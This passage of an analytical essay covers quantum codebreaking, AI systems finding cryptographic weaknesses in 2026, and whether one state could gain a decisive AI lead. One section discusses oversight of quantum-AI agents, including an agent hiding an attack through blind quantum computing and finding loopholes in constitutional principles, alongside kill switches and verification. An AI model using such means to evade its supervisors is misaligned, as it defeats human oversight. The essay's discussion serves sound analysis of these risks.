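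The first machine would also be slow. At five days per key, Gidney's design would break about 70 RSA keys a year. Google's faster design would break roughly 25,000 elliptic-curve keys a year, but modern browsers and messaging apps create a new key for each session or even more often. A state with such a machine could not read a whole country's traffic. It would have to pick targets, such as a foreign minister's calls or an older system that used one RSA key for years. Analysts would then have to translate and interpret the results and pass them on while they were still useful.

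Forgery requires breaking far fewer keys. According to Babbush and colleagues, elliptic-curve signatures protect, among other things, software and firmware updates, electronic passports, website addresses and administrators' access to cloud computers. A software company may use the same signing key for years, so even a slow quantum computer would have time to break it. The attacker could then sign any number of false updates on an ordinary laptop. Lindsay adds that an attacker could falsify the codes that protect weapons stockpiles, or send disinformation, such as a false announcement on the eve of an election, from senior officials' secure accounts.

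Attackers exploited a weakness in an outdated algorithm to forge a Microsoft certificate, which let their Flame spyware pose as a Windows update. Researchers discovered Flame in 2012 on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries, where it had stolen documents and recorded conversations for years. Within a week of the discovery, Microsoft had stopped its software from trusting the certificates involved. An attacker with a large quantum computer could forge many more companies' signatures, and the victims would have no quick fix if every available public-key method were vulnerable. But the attacker would still need a way to deliver the false update, and each use would risk discovery.

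### Whether the machine could stay secret

An NSA general counsel whom Lindsay quotes thought the advantage would go to a country that acquired the machine secretly and kept it for several years. Victims who knew about the machine would rush to change their encryption or stop putting secrets on vulnerable networks. The owner therefore has a reason to read messages, which leaves no trace, and to save forgery for a crisis, because more dramatic uses are more likely to expose the machine and end its usefulness.

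Lindsay doubts that anyone could keep such a computer secret. Companies such as Google and IBM now lead the field and advertise their progress, and intelligence agencies leak. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was paying for research towards a codebreaking quantum computer as part of an $80 million programme.

Public information has become less complete since Lindsay wrote. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues published the resources their attack would need but withheld the design, arguing that researchers should stop giving details to potential attackers. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof that let others check that they had a working design without seeing it. Withholding the design may not have delayed attackers much. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent group openly published a design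 needing similar resources in June.

A state might find mathematics easier to hide than a large machine. If its experts had discovered Gidney's improvements in 2019, they would have known that a million qubits were enough while the rest of the world thought 20 million were needed. Outsiders could then have misjudged which quantum computers were dangerous, even if they knew the size of every one.

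### Bletchley Park

The closest precedent for what the owner of a secret quantum computer might hope for is British codebreaking during the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a large part of Germany's military radio traffic, including messages encrypted on the Enigma and Lorenz machines, and Germany never realised how much they were reading.

In the second half of 1941 the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer Atlantic convoys around groups of German submarines. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years.

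Decrypted messages can be of little use without the forces to act on them. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew from decrypted messages the German plan for an airborne invasion, including the date. The Germans took the island in under two weeks anyway, because the defenders had almost no aircraft and too few radios and heavy weapons. Historians still argue over whether the commander also misread a warning about a landing from the sea.

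The Allies could also lose this source of intelligence. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley could not read their messages for about ten months. Codebooks that British sailors recovered from a sinking submarine helped Bletchley read the messages again. German commanders strictly limited radio traffic while preparing their Ardennes offensive of December 1944, and the attack surprised the Allies. German codebreakers also read many of the British navy's convoy signals in 1942.

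Britain's lead in codebreaking therefore doesn't meet any definition of a decisive advantage. Britain read German air force messages from 1940 but could not return to France in strength until 1944, alongside a huge American army and while most of Germany's forces were fighting in the east. A quantum computer could attack many countries' systems at once and could forge messages as well as read them, so its owner might gain more than Britain did. The owner would still need ships, troops or political pressure to use what it learned.

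### The race to change encryption

The best defence against a large quantum computer is to leave no valuable data protected by encryption it can break. Lindsay calls the quantum threat a "self-denying prophesy", since the more people believe in it, the harder they work to prevent it. He gives the example of the bomber, which Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 would always get through. Fear of bombing helped drive Britain to build the radar and fighter defences that won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

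How much the defenders lose depends on when they finish changing their encryption, how long their secrets matter and when the machine arrives. Lindsay works through three scenarios. Suppose that a ministry completes the change in 2031 and that its secrets stay sensitive for 20 years:

- If the machine arrives in 2028, its owner can read current as well as stored messages and can forge signatures.
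- If it arrives in 2036, the ministry's new messages are safe, but the owner can read those recorded before 2031, some of which remain sensitive until 2051.
- If it arrives in 2055, the stored messages no longer matter.

Lindsay thought the late arrival was by far the most likely scenario and the early one the least likely. But he was writing in 2020, when the best estimate of the qubits needed was 20 million, and he considered anything sooner than ten years overly optimistic. Estimates are now far lower, and experts give substantial odds of such a machine within the next decade, so the middle scenario looks more likely for secrets that must last a generation. The loss of intelligence would be serious, but the machine's owner could not take over current communications.

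The US government has set deadlines that would make the early scenario less likely. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 22 June 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reported. Federal agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 to finish the rest. Starting with key exchange makes sense because spies can store today's encrypted messages and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer, whereas a forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the old method.

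The order's category of high-value assets excludes national security systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. A strategy published the day after the order sets similar deadlines for the military, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Every military system must support post-quantum methods or be retired by the end of 2030, and must use those methods by the end of 2031. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move even faster. The same day, US agencies jointly warned about cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies had found.

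Progress so far is uneven. Heffernan reports that about 70 per cent of browser traffic to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, uses a post-quantum method alongside an older one, but only about 15 per cent of the website servers behind Cloudflare do. A reader's connection may therefore be safe as far as Cloudflare but vulnerable between Cloudflare and the newspaper or government office that runs the site. Equipment with built-in keys is harder to change, and the NSA warns that organisations which buy the wrong hardware now may have to replace it at great cost. The federal deadlines also do not bind the states and counties that run American elections.

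Upgrading encryption can't protect messages that a spy has already copied. The new encryption methods could have weaknesses too, and a recent result found by AI has lowered confidence in one family of them, though the NSA left the standards unchanged. Still, every system that switches in time makes a quantum computer less valuable to the state that has it. A state could spend years building one in secret and find that its most important targets had already switched to encryption the machine couldn't break.

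### Sensing and simulation

Quantum sensors, which use atoms to measure time, gravity and magnetic fields, are closer to military use than quantum computers. Krelina reports that armed forces are already testing them for navigation where an enemy has jammed satellite signals. They may also help find tunnels and submarines. Finding submarines reliably would matter most for the balance of power, because nuclear states count on their submarines to survive a first strike. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive can detect it only about ten times as far away, and natural magnetic noise reduces that range further. To navigate or search by magnetism and gravity, a military also needs detailed maps of those fields.

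Quantum computers may become useful for simulating molecules and materials before they can break codes. Webster and colleagues estimate that their design could solve a standard problem in the physics of materials with 58,000 qubits, fewer than it would need to break RSA-2048. A state might use such a machine to find better batteries, catalysts or explosives. It would then have to test and manufacture them, which would give its rivals time to notice and copy them.

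## AI as a codebreaker, and AI combined with quantum computers

A state may not need a quantum computer to break its rivals' codes. Every public-key method depends on a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. Anyone who finds an easy way to solve that problem can break the method, perhaps on an ordinary computer. Such a discovery would be easier to hide than a large quantum computer, and easier to steal. In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses of this kind. None of the published attacks breaks the encryption that protects normal internet traffic, but AI companies have also found weaknesses they are keeping secret.

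### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. By 2026 it had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional standards. It relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK started from a simple lattice, disguised it with a change of coordinates and published the disguised version. To forge a signature, an attacker had to work out how the two lattices matched. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a serious flaw.

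Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations, found a weakness in HAWK. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published research and mathematical software. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but did not know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. One copy of the model considered the key idea and rejected it too early. Another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

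The attack halves the effective length of a HAWK key. For the smallest version, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security. It would then have lost the efficiency that was its main attraction, and its designers withdrew it from the competition the next day.

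Cryptographers largely agree that the attack was not very original. A blog post on cryptographic engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), found that it used familiar tools more thoroughly but involved no fundamentally new mathematics. Daan van Gent, who had worked on a similar attack, thought that only one modest step had been missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week.

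A codebreaking agency, though, needs someone to try every known tool on every system its rivals use. This work doesn't require originality, but there have never been enough experts to do it. Any government can afford $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, so it knew about the attack at least four weeks before most of the field did.

Mythos made less progress against symmetric ciphers. It sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the victim would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. *some notes about anthropics new results* gives a reason to expect this difference to last. The designers of a symmetric cipher can make it as messy as they like, but a public-key method needs a neat mathematical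 structure with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and an attacker may find a shortcut too.

### Factoring larger RSA numbers

AI can also make old attacks cheaper. The RSA numbers are public challenges that test how large a key people can break, and the record had been 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 with the help of the company's coding agent. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. In both cases the agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors, which are also used to train AI, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

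*New RSA number factored* rates factoring the 862-bit number as about as hard as breaking a 74-bit symmetric key. By the standard formula behind such ratings, a 1,024-bit RSA key takes about 30 times as much work to break as RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. Weis therefore warned that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment still uses. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are safe from this method unless someone improves the mathematics.

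### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers, produced with unreleased Claude models, about the mathematics meant to replace RSA. The most prominent described a quantum algorithm that attacks the type of lattice used in two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The company had sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed a panel to review such findings. The panel, called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

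Both standards hide a secret in a set of equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the numbers 3 and 5, and all sums wrap round at 17, as hours wrap round at 12. One equation might add 4 times the first number to 7 times the second. The true total is 47, which wraps to 13, but the owner of the secret publishes 14. Anyone could find the secret with school algebra if the equations were exact. The errors, combined with hundreds of unknowns, turn the task into a search for the right point in an enormous lattice, and nobody knows a fast way to do it.

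In an unstructured lattice the multipliers are all random, so 256 equations with 256 unknowns need 65,536 of them. In a structured lattice the first row of 256 determines all the others. Each new row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the number that drops off the end returns at the front with its sign reversed. This makes keys much smaller and faster to use, but the pattern may help an attacker. The length of the row, 256 here, is the ring degree, *n*. ML-KEM combines several of these blocks into a larger grid, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank, *k*, which ranges from two in its smallest version to four in its largest.

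Cryptographers judge an attack partly by how fast its running time grows with the size of the problem. Anthropic's algorithm is quasi-polynomial for a fixed rank, so its running time grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than an exponential. The table gives a simple example of each kind of growth.

| Ring degree *n* | Polynomial: *n*³ | Quasi-polynomial: *n* to the power log₂ *n* | Exponential: 2 to the power *n* |
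|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

A quasi-polynomial attack needs fewer operations than an exponential one once *n* is large enough, but the table's examples leave out a multiplier that a real attack has in its exponent. With a multiplier of 16, the quasi-polynomial entry for *n* = 256 rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰²⁴, far above the exponential entry beside it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for such an attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, breaking RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm takes about 2³⁰ of the most resource-intensive operations.

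The designers of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also happened to choose a form that limits the new attack. The attack's advantage appears as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher levels of security by raising *k*. Because *k* appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, each increase makes the attack much slower. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that a third standard of this family uses a degree of 512 or 1,024, which is still much too small for the attack to gain an advantage. He advises organisations that already use these methods to do nothing for now, since a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.

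This is good evidence about the present attack but weaker evidence about future ones, because the reviewers expect improvements soon and do not know whether these will make real keys easier to break. They recommend using the highest security level that each application can support and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. They also want NIST to standardise more alternatives, even slower ones. Unstructured lattices look like a good candidate, since Anthropic found no better attack on them and three of its other papers strengthened the case for their security.

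Another new line of attack on structured lattices runs on ordinary computers. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle, deciding whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true together, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The reviewers call the attacks that followed "slightly subexponential", meaning that the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. This is a modest theoretical gain, and the reviewers still consider the best known attacks on the two standards far beyond practical reach. But researchers had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years, and their confidence in RSA and its replacements also comes largely from a long failure to find a fast method to break them.

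### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", Matishak and Martin reported. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, and Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, pointed out that it also did not say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public.

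Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that answered some of these questions. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the affected systems. They also now plan to change the encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

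The discovery probably affects some of the older public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, since the post-quantum standards replace those. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the centre also confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. The NSA's guidance still allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet, which suggests that no one can break RSA at that size.

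A weakness can also be real without being usable, as with the larger HAWK keys. On 3 December, the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and the later statement did not contradict them. Investors were less calm, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a plunge in cryptocurrencies, which depend on digital signatures, and a surge in the shares of cybersecurity companies.

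### A secret lead, and a disclosed one

The December warnings make a secret codebreaking lead easier to imagine. Two private companies knew of weaknesses in the world's encryption that outsiders did not know about, and a hostile state that made the same discoveries would have had strong reason to keep them secret.

Such a secret can last a long time. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher that became an American standard discovered a powerful general attack, now known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the attack secret. Academic cryptographers did not publish the method until about 1990.

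A lead of 16 years looks much less likely today. In the 1970s few people outside governments worked on codebreaking. Now several companies have AI systems that can do it, and two of them found these weaknesses independently within a few months. If more laboratories in more countries build models of similar ability, someone else will probably find the same weaknesses. The companies also reported them to defenders who already had a replacement to install, so a state that had been planning to exploit them may gain little.

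However, the companies took their findings to the US government, whose NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Britain received a briefing, but other countries know only what the public statements contain. They must trust the US not to exploit what it learned before they finish changing their systems. From the point of view of Brazil or India, a foreign government, though a democratic one, already holds this kind of lead.

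The US government may soon have more control over such discoveries. The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI research into cryptography, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The measures reportedly under consideration include security clearances for researchers and a requirement to submit significant findings to the agency first (Alspach, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, 2026). Google and Anthropic have reportedly already paused much of their own research in this area.

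Officials fear that China could steal the results, and limiting access would reduce the chances of theft. But restrictions would also slow the search for flaws by the people most likely to report them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, restrictions in one country could give a secretive rival the lead they were meant to prevent.

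### Whether AI needs quantum computers

Kop's Futurium essay treats AI and quantum computing as parts of a single danger. He reports that many experts think AGI will require both, but he names none of them. The events of 2026 count against the idea, because the models that weakened HAWK, attacked the lattices and found the undisclosed flaws all ran on ordinary chips. If AI can already do expert work in cryptography on such chips, rapid progress does not require quantum hardware.

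The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory, make a more careful case in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They concede that quantum computing and AI "remain largely distinct technologies" today, but argue that AI with access to a quantum computer will eventually be able to do things that other AI cannot. Their best example is training data. An AI system learns from examples to predict how molecules behave, but ordinary computers cannot calculate accurate examples when electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could supply them, and could also supply data about matter that experimenters can barely reach, such as the fuel in a fusion reactor just before ignition.

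Their argument about codebreaking is weaker. They infer from fifty years of failure to find a fast classical method of factoring that AI without a quantum computer will not find one either, since the training and computing required would grow exponentially with the size of the number. This may be true of an AI system that has to learn factoring from examples. But Claude broke HAWK by looking for a better method, proving to itself that the method worked and writing a program to carry it out, not by studying thousands of broken keys. The fifty years of failure are some evidence that no fast classical method exists for breaking RSA, but they are weaker evidence now that AI systems can search for one too.

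Spiropulu and Neven also expect quantum computers to help with optimisation, which means finding the best of a vast number of options. For many such problems the known gain is quadratic, like that of Grover's algorithm, so a trillion steps become about a million. Slow hardware can easily cancel that gain. Suppose that checking one option takes 1,000 basic operations. A cluster of a million ordinary processors, each doing a billion operations a second, checks a trillion options a second. A quantum computer doing 100,000 reliable operations a second completes only 100 search steps a second. At these speeds, the quantum computer is faster only for searches that would take each machine more than three years. Some quantum algorithms offer exponential gains, which would outweigh this difference in speed, but they apply to narrower classes of problem.

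Quantum computers have so far done very little to improve AI. Spiropulu and Neven point to a calculation, run on Google's Willow processor, of how information spreads through a complex quantum system. They call it the first known case of a quantum computer beating supercomputers at an algorithm relevant to AI. The calculation could help reveal the structure of molecules, and Google and researchers at Berkeley have shown that related methods can reveal the shapes of small organic molecules. These demonstrations are useful in chemistry and physics, but they have not made any AI system better at planning, persuasion or research in general.

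AI has done more for quantum computing. In 2024 Google published AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer, and it made about 6 per cent fewer mistakes than the most accurate earlier method. AI may help even more with algorithms, because it is now good at the kind of mathematical work that lowered the estimates for breaking RSA-2048. An AI system could therefore bring Q-Day closer even if qubits did not improve. The lattice attack already combines the two technologies, since an AI system running on ordinary chips devised it, but carrying it out would require a quantum computer that nobody has built.

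### Agents with quantum computers

Kop predicted in 2025 that AI agents would become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years, or by about 2028 to 2030. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a quantum-AI agent. If the term covers any AI agent that can use a quantum computer, such agents were already possible when he wrote, because companies such as IBM rent out quantum computers over the internet, and an AI agent with an account can write a program, submit it and read the answer.

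But Kop also expects these agents to break classical encryption. They could do that with quantum hardware only after Q-Day. Judging by expert forecasts and company plans for a codebreaking quantum computer, his date is possible but optimistic. An agent that reasons on quantum hardware, rather than just sending it occasional jobs, is even further off. The best current machines have around a hundred qubits, while a large language model has many billions of adjustable numbers, and engineers have no practical way to load that much data into a quantum computer.

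The claim about oversight matters most for the wider scenario, because a system that nobody can inspect is harder to control. Kop argues that observing a quantum system changes it, so supervisors could not observe a quantum-AI agent's processing as it happens. The physics is correct. Researchers can pause an ordinary neural network, copy every number inside it and study the copy, but measuring a superposition destroys it, and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly.

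The problem is much smaller, though, for an agent that only uses a quantum computer. The agent has to send its instructions and receive its results in ordinary bits, so a supervisor can record both, and can recognise Shor's algorithm in the instructions without looking at the qubits. A quantum computer also depends on constant correction by ordinary electronics, so its operators can stop a calculation within a fraction of a second. Kop himself suggests a switch that would stop a calculation by forcing the processor out of its quantum state.

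An agent could in principle hide an attack by using blind quantum computing, which lets a user with a small quantum device run a program on a larger, remote machine without its operator learning what the program does. The operator could refuse such jobs. Supervisors also have new tools. In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed how an ordinary computer can check a quantum computer's work, assuming that quantum computers cannot solve the noisy equations behind lattice cryptography. Better attacks on lattices could therefore weaken this check as well as lattice-based encryption.

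Kop proposes "Quantum-Resistant Constitutional AI" as a remedy. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and he worries that an agent could use quantum computing to find loopholes in them. It is hard to see how quantum computing would help, because quantum algorithms speed up problems with a precise mathematical form, and an instruction such as "do not deceive people" has none. An agent would need a good understanding of language and people to find a loophole in it, and AI systems already acquire that understanding on ordinary chips.

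Kop also argues that people cannot oversee the machines because they are too fast to follow. That argument already applies to AI without quantum hardware. Mythos took a week to find its improved attack on weakened AES. According to Anthropic, two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

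## Whether one state could get far enough ahead in AI

A lead in AI would give a state broader abilities than breaking its rivals' codes would, because the same AI systems can write software, plan operations, help design weapons and help build better AI. Rivals can stop the codebreaking by changing their encryption, but countries that fell behind in AI would have no comparable fix. Their safety would depend on how far behind they were and how soon they could catch up.

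### "Rogue states"

People who worry about this scenario often picture the state that gets ahead as a "rogue state", a term from American foreign policy. In the 1990s, American officials used it for hostile governments they accused of breaking international rules, sponsoring terrorism and seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, listed five in 1994: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department switched to "states of concern" in 2000, when it was trying to negotiate with some of these governments, but George W. Bush's administration soon revived the old term.

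The political scientist Robert Litwak objected that the label identified opponents of the United States rather than a type of conduct. Cuba was on the list largely because of American domestic politics. Syria sponsored terrorist groups and had chemical weapons, but it was usually left off because Washington wanted its help in the Middle East peace process. Other critics, such as Noam Chomsky, think the United States itself meets the definition.

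*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, and treats China separately as a rival superpower. A rogue state in this sense is almost by definition too weak to win a race to superintelligence. The countries that could win are large and rich, and which of them counts as hostile depends on who is judging, since from Beijing's point of view the hostile state with the best AI is the United States.

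### What three states could obtain

A government can build advanced AI, steal it, rent it or download it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the finished model. Anyone with enough chips can run these "open-weight" models without the developer's permission.

| | North Korea | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Nothing near the frontier | Strong models, with fewer and less efficient chips | The strongest public models, all from private companies |
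| Steal | Weights, or money to buy chips | Weights and research secrets | Little to gain, since its own companies lead |
| Rent | Small amounts of computing, under false names | Data centres abroad | Its own companies' data centres |
| Download | Open-weight models some months behind the best | The same models, the best of them Chinese | The same models |

North Korea has no advanced chip industry and generates very little electricity, about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year by South Korean estimates. A data centre drawing one gigawatt around the clock would use almost 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would pay for tens of thousands of AI chips, but the government would still have to get them past sanctions and find the power to run them.

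North Korea can download a good model for free, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, although Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The previous version scored 33 per cent. A model like that could make North Korea's hackers more dangerous, but it can't put North Korea ahead, because every other country can download it too.

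China is the only plausible challenger to the United States, and its main weakness is computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips need more electricity for the same work. The estimate compares single sites rather than national totals, and a determined government could link several sites or concentrate its chips in one.

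Some American chips also reach China despite export controls. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte was trying to trace advanced Nvidia servers that had apparently ended up in Shanghai, according to a news item alongside 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026). Gigabyte said it had legally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia as samples in late 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. With the same efficiency gains, the smaller site, which has a fourteenth of the computing power, could run roughly as much AI of today's quality next year as the larger site can run now. The larger site would also have better models by then, so China would stay about a year behind on this measure unless it got more chips.

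China may not be trying very hard to close the gap. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any race to AGI had begun by 2025. They point out that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and many strong models were open-weight.

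### How a small lead could grow

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Writers on AI now call this cycle of machines designing better machines recursive self-improvement, and many use the term even when people still do most of the work.

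The dominance camp expects this cycle to widen even a small lead. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far no company has pulled that far ahead. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November.

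Suppose one state is six months ahead of another when it automates its AI research, and its research then runs ten times as fast. If the follower takes six months to reach the same point, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. If the follower speeds up sooner, by copying the method or discovering it independently, much of the gain disappears. The last column of the table also assumes that AI became twice as efficient every year at the old pace.

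| When the follower also speeds up tenfold | Final gap, in progress at the old pace | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 6 months | 18 days | 1.4 times |
| 1 month later | 15 months | 6 weeks | 2.4 times |
| 3 months later | 2 years 9 months | About 3 months | 6.7 times |
| 6 months later | 5 years | 6 months | 32 times |

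In the bottom row, automated research raises the leader's efficiency from 1.4 to 32 times the follower's, but the follower is still six months behind. The leader's position is much stronger if dominance depends on the size of the gap, but not if it depends on crossing a threshold, because the follower would still cross it six months later.

In the example, research speeds up once and then stays at its new pace. It could also keep accelerating. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses the equation that economists often use for this, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* to the power *r*, where *A* is the AI's current capability:

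- If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. A follower six months behind on the same curve stays a fixed number of times less capable.
- If *r* is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the curve rises towards a vertical line at some finite date.

Hyperbolic growth would turn a small lead into a very large one. If *r* = 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the growth curve becomes vertical. A leader 12 months from that point would therefore be 1.5 times as capable as a follower 18 months from it. The leader would be twice as capable after six months, seven times as capable after eleven months, and about 60 times as capable three days before its curve became vertical.

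Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects real growth to reach infinity, and he shows that even approaching it is harder than the equation implies. Improvement comes in cycles, which take time. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. Growth can approach a vertical line only if cycles shrink towards zero length, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the important ones can shrink that far. He finds it more plausible that growth speeds up as machines replace people, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off near some ceiling.

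On that path, the leader's relative advantage would grow while automation was shortening its cycles, hold steady once both sides worked at machine speed, and shrink as the leader neared the ceiling and had less left to discover. The faster exponential growth could still put the leader far enough ahead. A tenfold speed-up that the follower cannot match for six months would produce the 32-fold advantage in the table, even without hyperbolic growth. But many of the models that Ord discusses measure efficiency, not intelligence. A state with 32 times the efficiency could run 32 times as many AI workers on the same chips, but those workers might be no more intelligent than its rival's.

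### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that research usually gets harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty new approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so the industry had to spend vastly more to keep up. Thorstad also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. A 1960 model fitted past population growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

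Bottlenecks would also limit how much automation could speed up AI research. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Speeding up AI research tenfold would therefore require automating almost everything that now takes time, including experiments that use thousands of chips for weeks.

The usual reply to the fishing argument is that every gain in efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In Ord's model, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power λ − β, where *A* is efficiency. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 15 per cent faster, because the added researchers more than make up for the harder problems.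 If the two values are swapped, each doubling makes growth about 13 per cent slower and the explosion gradually ends.

Nobody knows how high the returns to software research are. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss the most detailed study they know of. It found that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

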